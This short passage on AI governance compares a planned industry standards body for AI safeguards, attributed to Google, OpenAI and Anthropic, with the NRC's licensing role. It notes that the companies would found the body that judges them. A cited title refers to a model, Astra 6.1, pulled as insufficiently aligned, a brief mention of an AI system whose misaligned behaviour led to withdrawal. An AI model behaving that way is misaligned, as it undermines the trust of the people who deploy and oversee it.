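A standards body could eventually do part of the NRC's job for AI safeguards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set one up by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Like the NRC, it could approve a method for classifying safeguards without approving each classification. But the companies would be founding the body that judges them, and the NRC's approval matters because a plant needs a license to operate.
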